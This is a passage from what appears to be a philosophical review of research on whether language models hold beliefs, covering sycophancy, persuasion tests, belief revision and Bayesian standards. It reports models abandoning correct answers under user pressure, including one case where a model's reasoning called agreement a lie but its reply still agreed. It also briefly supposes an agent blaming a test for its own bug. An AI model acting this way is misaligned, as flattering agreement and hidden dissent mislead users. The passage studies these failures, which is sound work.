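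If models were only sounding agreeable, we might expect their stated positions to change more than their behavior. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 fit this pattern in debate and persuasion, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and neither did Gemini 2.5 Pro after reading. When a model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on.

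The reading experiments involved no social pressure, yet the models tended to move toward the politics of what they had read. This didn't depend much on the passages about the issue in question. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, Grok 4 shifted about as often after reading conservative texts as it had with the full texts, so the general tone or outlook of the books seems to have been enough to shift it.

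### Asking models how sure they are

Psychologists have found that people who are clear about an attitude, and sure it is correct, resist persuasion better. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to strengthen models' resistance in a similar way. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful posts, then sent up to four rounds of persuasive but false messages. After each round, they asked the question again, but kept that question and its answer out of the conversation.

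On average, GPT-4o mini resisted being talked out of a right answer in 72% of cases, compared with only 3.5% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Size didn't reliably predict resistance, since one Qwen model gave in more often than another a tenth of its size.

Huang and colleagues then had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer. This lowered their resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by almost 19 points on average, but Mistral 7B's rose a lot on general knowledge. A model's confidence usually declined for several rounds before it changed its answer.

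Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a number may bring out doubts that would otherwise have no effect, or that the number has little to do with what keeps the answer stable. All six models were small or old, so the result may not apply to current ones. Still, it is a reason not to assume that what strengthens a person's belief will also strengthen a model's.

### Where sycophancy comes from

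Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence "sycophancy". They usually attribute it to training on human approval. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people will rank higher, then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2025, when it blamed an unwanted change in a model's behavior on giving too much weight to short-term signs of users' preferences.

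Shapira and colleagues show mathematically when this happens. In an idealized version of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*<sup>*βr*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's predicted score and *β* is how hard the training pushes for high scores. Suppose a user says something false, every answer that agrees scores *d* points more than every answer that corrects the user, and nothing else affects the score. Then

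new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × *e*<sup>*βd*</sup>

If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing were 1/4. With *βd* = 1, training multiplies those odds by about 2.7, so the model then agrees 40% of the time. But if it agreed only 1% of the time before, it agrees less than 3% of the time afterward. The same preference for flattery therefore increases agreement most where the model was unsure to begin with. Shapira and colleagues often found that agreement scored higher, and this changed the models' behavior in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

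This can't be the whole story, because some sycophancy appears before any training on approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested thirteen versions of five families of small open models, from the end of pretraining to release. They measured how firmly a model held an answer separately from how strongly a user's suggestion moved it. The lead of the model's answer *a* over a suggested answer *x* is

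lead = log *p*(*a*) − log *p*(*x*)

and the push is how much of this lead the suggestion takes away. The model can switch to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a model that gives the right answer 80% and a wrong one 10% has a lead of about 2.1, so a push of 3 overturns it. A model that gives them 98% and 0.5% has a lead of about 5.3 and keeps its answer under the same push. Someone who counted only changed answers would call the second model less sycophantic, though the suggestion moved both equally.

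Later training increased the lead by a factor of roughly two to twenty, usually without a matching gain in accuracy, so greater knowledge does not explain why the models became firmer. Before this training, all the pretrained models already moved toward an answer suggested in the prompt.

Later training made models more likely to give way in conversation. When a user merely said that an answer seemed wrong, the pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept it. The versions with later training gave up many of their right answers, including 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named another answer, most of these versions abandoned firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing the user's view against its own confidence would have given up its firmest answers less often.

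Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reach a somewhat different conclusion from 741 versions of 30 models. Most of the models already gave way under pressure before the later training, which then increased this tendency in some models and reduced it in others. In one model, it rose sharply partway through pretraining, when the developers added text containing instructions. The results may differ because Huang and Cai used moral questions and wrote the model's first answer themselves, whereas Yao and colleagues let models answer factual questions and then challenged them. Models may be more likely to drop an answer they didn't produce.

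Huang and Cai also found that training after pretraining largely determines which questions a model gives way on. Two models with the same pretraining can be about equally sycophantic overall but give way on different topics. Training on approval is therefore one of several causes of sycophancy, and a model's overall score is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a particular question.

### How much do current models give way?

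A single score can also hide different weaknesses. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral cases. They compared each conversation with an otherwise identical one without pressure from the user, so that ordinary variation in a model's answers wouldn't count as giving in to it.

Stating the opposite opinion generally swayed different models than only questioning the answer did. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a user gave a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild objection. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15 points. Opus 5 showed little change in either case.

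Claude Sonnet 5 was much easier to sway when it was uncertain. Overall, it changed its verdict 26 percentage points more often after the confident opinion. The increase was 92 points on ten cases where its own answers had been divided, and about 18 points on cases where it had given the same answer 21 times in a row. So current models hold some positions more firmly than others, but they can still be swayed from answers they have given consistently.

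Longer arguments have larger effects. In a test called SPINE, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a mistaken user who never conceded and made a new argument on every turn. Each question in one set of 100 rested on a false factual assumption, and each question in another set rested on a stereotype. A model failed if it asserted the false assumption or the stereotype as a general truth. Suspending judgment therefore didn't count, although it did for Sokol and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model had failed by the fifth and the twenty-fifth turn.

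| Model | False assumption, turn 5 | False assumption, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

These figures include some factual questions (2% to 8%) that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few users would argue about one fact for twenty-five turns, so the later columns are closer to a stress test than to everyday use.

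The models resisted stereotypes better than factual errors. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes but don't specifically train them to defend facts. Emotional appeals seemed to work best. A model's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20% of those with a faulty logical argument.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that three of these models write before a reply. When the models gave in on a fact, the correct position still appeared in their reasoning about 83% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and half the time for Claude Sonnet 5. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek had correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a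 correction, but its reply contained none.

This looks like the behavior of those participants in Asch's experiments who knew the group was wrong and went along with it anyway. If so, the model changed the attitude it reported but kept its belief, and it failed to be honest. But a fact can appear in a model's reasoning even if the model no longer accepts it, for example when the model states a view before abandoning it. The cases in which the correct position had disappeared are also harder to explain as politeness.

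Models may be more sycophantic when they work as agents. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated feedback and chances to reconsider increased sycophancy, and that more capable models sometimes drifted further.

### Does firmness count for less if it comes from training?

Developers now try to train sycophancy out of their models. Sokol and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic's statement that it trained Claude Opus 4.7 on synthetic data about users who push back. The problem isn't solved, and *FIGS* (2026), another test of sycophancy in long conversations, describes no training fix as established yet. Even if the training worked, a sceptic could say that the model had only learned not to back down and that its beliefs were no firmer. Similarly, a call-center worker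 whose manager forbids refunds will firmly refuse them even when the worker thinks the customer deserves one.

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 400 cases in which models had given way, and its resistance to persuasion rose from 60% to 99%. But just telling the unmodified model to keep its correct answers raised its resistance to 95%. The instruction contained no evidence about medicine or anything else, so it presumably changed how the model handled disagreement rather than what it took to be true. The same kind of training raised Llama 3.3 70B's resistance only from 13% to 14%.

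Still, a model's firmness can be genuine even if it was taught, just as a person's beliefs can. A juror who has learned to recognize a lawyer's tricks doesn't believe the verdict any less. Sokol and colleagues think a belief that developers instilled late in training could be as central as one from pretraining. In their view, the test is whether the model also stays firm under kinds of pressure, and on claims, that the training didn't cover. A model that resists only familiar tricks has learned to recognize those tricks, which doesn't show that it holds the belief firmly.

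Firmness should also vary with the claim. If training made a model defend its guess about an obscure battle as stubbornly as 2 + 2 = 4, we would learn little about its beliefs from either defense. When a user suggested another answer, Qwen2.5 7B, one of the small models that Yao and colleagues tested, gave up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones. We would expect a believer to behave this way, and the behavior is just as informative even though training produced it.

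Training can also make a model too firm. Yao and colleagues note that a larger lead makes wrong answers harder to correct, just as it protects right ones from bad suggestions. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had to reply briefly, reducing sycophancy also reduced their ability to correct themselves, though this changed when they had space to reason. Rewarding a model only for keeping its position may therefore produce something closer to dogmatism than to belief.

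If a sceptic discounts a model's firmness because developers trained it in, they should also discount its giving way when training on human approval caused that. The small models that Yao and colleagues followed mostly kept their answers under a bare objection until later training taught them to give way. A sceptic who sets aside everything developers added would have to judge those earlier versions, which look more like believers on this test than the chatbots made from them.

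## Do models change their answers for good reasons?

A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees may be right to do so, because the user may have made a good argument that it would be wrong to ignore. To judge whether the model should have changed its answer, we need to know how far the evidence should have moved it.

### Two standards for changing one's mind

The best-known rules for all-or-nothing beliefs come from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the theory its name, AGM. Roughly, when a believer learns something new, the rules require that:

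1. the believer accepts the new information,
2. their beliefs are consistent afterward, and
3. they give up as little as possible of what they believed before.

Suppose Ines believes that the museum opens every day except Monday, and that today is Tuesday. At the door she finds a notice that the museum is closed today. If she accepts this, she has to give up one of those two beliefs, but she has no reason to stop believing that the museum has a café. The rules don't determine which of the two she should give up, so the theory adds a ranking of how reluctant she is to give up each.

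These rules ignore how strong the evidence is and how sure the believer was beforehand. Bayes's rule takes both into account. For a claim *p* and evidence *E*,

odds of *p* after *E* = odds of *p* before *E* × Pr(*E* | *p*) ÷ Pr(*E* | not-*p*)

The last part compares how probable the evidence would be if *p* were true and if it were false. Suppose Tomas gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that his sister lives in Lisbon, but only 4 to 1 that an old classmate lives in Porto. For each of them, an online directory lists a different city from the one he believes, and such an entry is 20 times as probable if he is wrong as if he is right. His odds should fall to 50 to 1 for his sister, or a probability of 98%, and to 1 to 5 for the classmate, or 17%. He should change his mind about the classmate but not about his sister, although the evidence was equally strong in both cases.

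If a friend only asks "Are you sure?", neither belief should change much. The question may be weak evidence, since people probably ask it a little more often when someone is wrong. If they ask it 25% more often, the probability for the classmate falls from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 76% (3.2 to 1), and the probability for the sister stays at about 99.9%. Asking again adds almost no evidence, because a friend who has asked once is likely to repeat the question whether or not Tomas is right.

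A rational believer can therefore hold a belief firmly and still be willing to revise it. Tomas is right to keep his belief about his sister after one directory entry, but two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring the odds down to 1 to 8. So we can learn little about a model's rationality from whether it changed its answer until we compare the change with the evidence.

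### Advice from another model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, made this comparison, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two answers. They then showed it an answer from a made-up second model, which they described as right anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time. Because they had invented the second model, they could choose whether it agreed or disagreed.

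The researchers showed Gemma its first answer in some runs when it made its final choice, and replaced that answer with "xx" in others. They couldn't hide a person's first answer this way, because the person would remember it.

When an adviser who is right a fraction *a* of the time disagrees with Gemma's first answer, Gemma should multiply the odds that the answer is correct by (1 − *a*)/*a*. For example, if Gemma is 80% sure and the adviser is right 70% of the time, the odds should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, or 63%, so Gemma should become less confident but keep its answer. An ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence in its first answer was lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

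| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin flip, and Gemma was told this in the prompt. It still usually followed the advice unless it was fairly sure of its own answer. Part of this was chance, because Gemma sometimes changed its answer even without advice. But across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. If Gemma had simply been deferring to others, as in sycophancy, we might expect agreeing advice to have had too much effect as well.

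Gemma tended to keep its first answer when it could see it. Overall, it changed 13.1% of its answers when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its first answer, these rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. When Gemma could see its answer and got no advice, it never switched, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high, although it had learned nothing new about the city.

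Gemma wasn't just copying the earlier text. In a test where it had to pick the even number out of two, the researchers replaced its right answers with wrong ones, and it corrected about three quarters of them. The bias disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed 33% of its answers with the earlier one visible and 31% with it hidden. Gemma should have relied more on the other model's answer, which is at least some evidence about the city, than on its own earlier answer, which came from the same weights and the same question.

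Still, Gemma was responding to reasons. It switched more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when it was more confident in its first answer, both of which are rational. But it gave too much weight to opposing advice, as did GPT-4o. Like Gemma, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also favored their own first answers. These models are now old, so the exact figures probably don't describe current ones. The method would be just as useful for testing newer models, because it separates good reasons for changing an answer from bad ones and measures the effect of each.

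### When someone takes back a reason

People also have to revise their beliefs when a reason for them turns out to be false. AGM distinguishes accepting new information from contraction, which is giving up a belief without accepting its opposite. If a colleague withdraws the claim that a meeting is on Thursday, we shouldn't conclude that it isn't on Thursday, because it may still be in the calendar for that day.

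An early test of such changes in language models borrowed a task from the psychologist Ruth Byrne. Someone learns that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. The natural conclusion is that she will study late. Adding the premise "If the library stays open, she will study late" gives a reason to doubt this, because the library might close. Adding "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late" instead doesn't, because it only gives her another reason to be there.

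In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models on Belief-R, a set of problems that follow this pattern. Each problem asks the model to choose between three conclusions, for example that she will study late, that she won't, or that she may or may not. Some problems call for changing a conclusion and others for keeping it. The models generally struggled to revise when they should have, and those that were better at revising often did worse when they should have kept their conclusion. Researchers need both kinds of problem because a model can score well on one kind just by tending to change its answers or tending to keep them.

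Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models in that study, but newer ones have a similar problem. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. In the simplest task, the rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B also has priority. Every model chose the right candidate in problems like this. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again.

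The answer is still B, who has the highest score. When the original answer remained correct in this way, the models gave it only 46.7% of the time on average, but when the remaining evidence favored someone else, they were right 93.1% of the time. They seem to have treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B, which is the mistake that contraction is meant to avoid.

When the models wrote brief reasoning before answering, they kept the right answer 74.5% of the time. For some of the remaining mistakes, the written reasoning showed that models had excluded a candidate altogether after it lost priority and compared only the other two. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising accuracy on answers they should have kept by about 3 percentage points across four tasks.

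Two sets of logic problems showed the same imbalance, but in stories where models had to track a changing situation, they were slightly worse at changing an answer than at keeping one. Training on one task improved performance on that task substantially, but on other tasks only modestly. This suggests that the models learned to handle that kind of problem rather than learning a general rule about withdrawn evidence.

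The models that Park and colleagues tested often abandoned a conclusion that still had enough support. The students who read invented stories about firefighters made the opposite mistake and kept a conclusion that had lost all its support. Both failed to work out what the remaining evidence supported, yet we don't usually infer from the students' mistake that they had no belief about firefighters.

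### Does confidence decide when a model gives way?

Under Bayes's rule, the more confident someone is in a belief, the stronger the evidence needed to overturn it. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* uses this to set a minimal requirement, calling a model "belief-consistent" if, on average, it doesn't defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. The requirement doesn't specify how deferential a model should be overall, since the right amount may depend on the task and on what users want.

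For example, suppose one model backs down on 60% of its unsure answers and 40% of its confident ones, while another backs down on 10% of its unsure answers and 20% of its confident ones. Only the first is belief-consistent, because it backs down less often when it is confident. If we counted only how often each model backed down, we would prefer the second.

There is evidence that confidence often has the right effect, making models less likely to change their answers. Kumaran and colleagues found this in their experiment, and Huang and colleagues found that answers with lower initial confidence were more likely to change under persuasion. But in Huang and colleagues' study, the models that changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 4.2 out of 5, so high confidence did little to prevent changes. And in most of the small models that Yao and colleagues tested, holding an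 answer firmly did little to stop a model from changing it once a user named another one.

Even a belief-consistent model can defend wrong answers if its confidence has little to do with whether it is right. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between confidence and correctness in models that reason at length before answering. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the right one would have the higher confidence about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. Long reasoning tended to make the models overconfident, perhaps much as writing an explanation strengthened the students' belief about firefighters.

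By comparison, the same measure was 88% for Gemma's confidence about latitudes. So whether a model should stand by a confident answer depends on how well its confidence predicts correctness on that kind of question. Similarly, a person who is often confidently wrong about directions should be quicker to change their mind when a passer-by disagrees. That person still has beliefs about which way to go, but isn't good at judging which to trust.

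### Can a believer have fixed weights?

In these experiments, models changed their answers within a conversation, but their weights didn't change. A sceptic can therefore still object that a model can't revise what its weights store and so, by Grace Helton's standard, doesn't believe it.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation. If a user gives a model the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then mentions Marie Curie, the model infers that it should give her nationality. They cite Xie and colleagues, who asked how a perfect Bayesian would infer the hidden idea behind such examples. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, behaved similarly and improved as it saw more examples.

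Gemma's response to advice supports this reply better than the example about nationalities, in which the model mostly learns what the user wants and doesn't have to give up anything it believed about Curie. Gemma started out fairly confident about a city, then became less confident after getting testimony against its answer. On Helton's definition, that is a revision, even though Gemma revised too much.

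But this leaves open whether a model has any lasting beliefs, because when the conversation ends, the model loses the evidence and returns to its old answer. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too, though they allow that a model might have only occurrent beliefs, which last no longer than the conversation.

That may concede too much. Imagine a man with a brain injury who remembers his earlier life but can't form new lasting memories. He believes his favorite café is open, walks there, finds the windows boarded up and stops believing it's open. An hour later he has forgotten the trip and sets out again. He still revised his belief in Helton's sense, which doesn't require a revision to last for any particular time. He also isn't irrational to set out again, because he no longer has the evidence. If we say he believed all week that the café was open, fixed weights don't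 stop a model from having lasting beliefs either.

A sceptic could answer that the man's stored memory of the café never changed and that the boarded windows only overrode it for an hour. That describes the model too. But to conclude that the model has no lasting beliefs, the sceptic would have to require that evidence change the stored state itself, and by that standard the man has none either. Helton's argument doesn't establish this requirement, because it concerns what someone should do with evidence they still have.

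Some chatbots also save notes that they can read in later conversations. If a note records that the café has closed, the next conversation starts with that evidence. The weights haven't changed, but the chatbot as a whole can keep the revision, much as the man could by writing in a diary. Philosophers have long disputed whether the diary is part of what he believes, and that dispute isn't specific to language models.

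### Can a model check its beliefs against the world?

Shanahan raised a different objection in 2022, that a believer must be able to tell truth from falsehood, which requires updating beliefs in light of evidence from the world. On its own, a language model has nothing outside its text to check its words against. It can assign a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan denies that this amounts to knowing where Burundi is. Someone can likewise know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without having learned a fact about the world.

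The objection applies to what Shanahan calls the "bare-bones" model, the network and its weights without the program that turns it into a chatbot. Shanahan thought it made sense to ask whether the larger system had beliefs, but still answered no for a simple chatbot. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan keeps the core of this position but softens some of it. He accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to "a completely passive entity", and considers conversational systems the more interesting case.

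Part of the argument relies on the fact that a model predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein object that this means inferring how a system works from its goal, a mistake much like the redescription fallacy. A model might predict text about Rwanda well by representing where countries are. But their reply doesn't answer the complaint about contact with the world, because even an accurate internal map of Africa wouldn't help a model notice that a border had moved.

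Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that the complaint fails too, because many people are dogmatic or biased and update their beliefs badly, yet still have beliefs. This doesn't quite answer the objection, since Shanahan required an ability, and people can have an ability they rarely use, as Helton's example of glass wrapped in padding shows.

They also give an example of ChatGPT updating well. They told it that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had picked one at random. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, the figure dropped to 0%. This answer is correct, but the example mainly tests reasoning, since ChatGPT could have answered equally well if there had been no marbles. Shanahan finds it harder to deny that models can reason, because whether a conclusion follows from some premises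 doesn't depend on their subject.

Cappelen and Dever's better argument is that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. If they do have the marbles, their message connects ChatGPT to that fact, just as a friend's letter can connect us to events abroad. ChatGPT and people both get information through an intermediary, text in one case and the senses in the other.

Cappelen and Dever argue that further testimony can settle a doubt about earlier testimony. This is their answer to the objection that a model that only reads has nothing but testimony, while a person who doubts what they see can check it by touching it or asking someone else. They add that a person who distrusts all their sources at once can't resolve that doubt by adding more sources.

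What matters is whether sources make their mistakes independently, not how many senses they involve. If two witnesses have never met and each one's report multiplies the odds of a claim by four, together they multiply the odds by sixteen. If one witness only repeats the other, the second report adds nothing. Sight and touch seldom go wrong for the same reason, whereas thousands of web pages can copy one error. The documents in which everyone baked cakes at 450°F all agreed because one program had written them. A model that can only read can still compare sources, but it will often have trouble telling which of them are independent.

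The situation is different for models with tools. Shanahan had already suggested that talk of belief would be less problematic for some systems that look things up, interpret images or control robots, such as one that made guesses about an image, checked them and retrained its language model to stop making the false ones. But many such systems at the time relied on fixed statistical patterns. One that produced the word "dog" might have been responding to a kennel in the picture rather than a dog. A robot called SayCan could fetch a sponge, but its language model had learned from text alone and suggested actions without information about whether a sponge was nearby.

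Today's coding agents are a better test. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as writing programs, running tests and trying something else when a plan fails. Suppose an agent expects a change to one file to fix a bug, but the program crashes when the agent runs it. No person wrote the error message to persuade the agent, and the program would have run if the agent had been right. The agent can then form and test another explanation. The crash is evidence from the world in the sense that Shanahan's objection requires, though it comes from a computer.

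An agent can still handle such evidence badly. It might ignore the crash, or blame the test when its own code is at fault. It may also trust a false web page, as the models in Slocum and colleagues' study did when a search result contradicted what they had learned. These failures are reasons to doubt a particular agent's judgment, but they don't show that it lacks access to evidence that could correct it.

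### Do standards of rationality apply to models at all?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrational things, which break the rules of rationality, from things to which those rules don't apply. They use a toaster as an example of the second kind, and we don't accuse a toaster of reasoning badly when it burns the bread. If the rules don't apply to language models either, then Gemma's errors about advice were inaccurate outputs but not failures of reason.

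Like Bernard Williams, Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. If someone falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant, the belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining the same thing. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of matching its training text. Even if it builds an internal picture of the world, that picture only needs to improve its predictions, whether or not it is true. So Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model doesn't generally have beliefs. It doesn't have to be consistent either, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions.

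Later training can change this by rewarding true answers. The model's internal states then also have the function of getting things right, and a model that believes both a claim and its negation is bound to get one of them wrong. Connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text selected for being true, might have the same effect. By this reasoning, the chatbots people use could have beliefs and be held to standards of consistency, even though the pretrained models they are built from can't be.

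To apply this to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure them. They ask a model whether *p* is the case and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes, then do the same for no. The model's degree of belief is

yes ÷ (yes + no)

If a model gives 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasive replies, its degree of belief in *p* is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This method measures only what the model would reveal when asked, so Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model that lies.

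They then use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to show why a model's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. We can score its inaccuracy by squaring each number's distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the squares. If *p* is true, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. If *p* is false, it is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. If the numbers were instead 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1 as the laws of probability require, the scores would be about 0.41 and 0.61. The second pair is more accurate whether or not *p* is true, so anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to prefer it.

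This argument depends on the claim that training gives models the aim of truth. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only what they take to be true, and raters also tend to reward agreement. A model trained this way may have truth as one aim among several. The standards still seem to apply, since people also form beliefs under pressure to please others, but it is harder to know which aim explains a given mistake.

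Inconsistent training text causes a similar difficulty. A chatbot that contradicts itself may be reasoning badly, or it may be accurately reproducing contradictions in the text it was trained on. In a companion study, Hofweber and colleagues therefore trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was, which they regard as largely a good sign. But when they used existing methods to update the model's beliefs, the results fell far short of an ideal Bayesian's.

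They don't consider that irrational of the model. In their view, language models aren't yet required to update by Bayes's rule, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. When researchers retrain or edit a model, they change it from outside, and the model isn't responding to a reason. But its beliefs should still be consistent with one another after the change. A model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F should therefore also deny that they bake at 350°F.

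This is a good account of retraining, and it explains why an attitude can have a non-rational origin and still be open to criticism. It is less convincing about conversations. Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence by observing the world and by communicating with others. A prompt that passes on another model's answer, along with how often that model is right, looks like communication of this kind, and Gemma adjusted its confidence in response to both. An agent that reads an error message is doing something close to observing. If these count as evidence, Bayes's rule applies within a conversation, and a model makes a reasoning mistake when it abandons its answer because of an adviser no more reliable than a coin flip.

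## What have direct comparisons of people and models found, and what would a fair one need?

People follow bad advice too, so Gemma's mistake doesn't show that models revise their beliefs worse than people do. To find out whether they do, researchers have to give people and models the same material, and few have done so. The attempt to talk models out of arithmetic had no human participants, and the choice blindness experiments tested only people.

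### Replies that changed someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster acknowledges this with the Greek letter delta. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compiled 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 of these posts. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers told each of eight models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5, that it had written the post, then showed it one reply at a time and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

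The models gave the same answer as the poster 54–59% of the time. Half the replies had earned a delta, so guessing would have matched 50%. Chen and colleagues report the result as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A perfect match would score 1. GPT-5.5 came closest to the posters, with a score of (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.178, and GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at 0.079.

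The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected more than 60% of those that had persuaded the poster. Even so, the models agreed with one another more than with the posters.

People and models responded to some of the same things. Both were more likely to accept long replies and replies with links, and less likely to give up a view that the post had stated at length or in absolute terms. But replies that used different words from the post, and so probably brought in new ideas, worked better on people and worse on models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though there were only about 60 such replies. It made no difference whether the post was about a fact, a value or a policy.

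This is weak evidence about how models revise their own beliefs, because the models were playing the poster and had never held the views in question. When Chen and colleagues asked the same eight models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all of them accepted fewer replies. Gemini rejected about three quarters of the successful replies as an observer, compared with only 16% when it played the poster.

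The nearest human counterpart would be other people who imagine that they wrote the post. They might not match the poster very well either, since two people with the same opinion can react differently to the same argument. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They had 76 people discuss a claim with GPT-5 and rate that claim and several related ones before and after. They then predicted each person's later ratings from those of someone else who had started with similar beliefs. These predictions were off by an average of 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 when a language model played the person.

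That difference is too small to favor the model, and the test used only one claim. But another person was no better a guide than a model. The level of agreement on ChangeMyView may therefore partly reflect how much people differ from one another, and we can't call it low until someone measures how often two people agree.

### Writing an essay about Putin

Another comparison is based on a classic experiment. In 1957, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts and actions conflict, and that they sometimes relieve it by changing what they think. In the usual test, students write an essay for a position they oppose. Those who feel they chose to write it should move toward the position more than those who had no choice, because the latter have the excuse of following an order.

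Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a version of this test. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then introduced what they described as an unrelated task, asking the model to set the essay aside, give its "true perceptions" and answer four questions about Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia.

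The larger of two studies consisted of 900 conversations with GPT-4o. In half, the researchers told the model whether to write an essay praising Putin or one criticizing him. In the other half, they said it could choose, but that one side would be more useful because they already had more essays for the other. GPT-4o rated Putin higher after praising him and lower after criticizing him. The gap between these ratings was about a third larger when the model had apparently chosen its side (2.32 standard deviations) than when it had followed an order (1.76).

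Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's tone might carry over into later answers, because a model predicts text that fits its context, but they argue that this couldn't explain why choice made a difference. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't explain the effect of choice either. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they don't think it is conscious.

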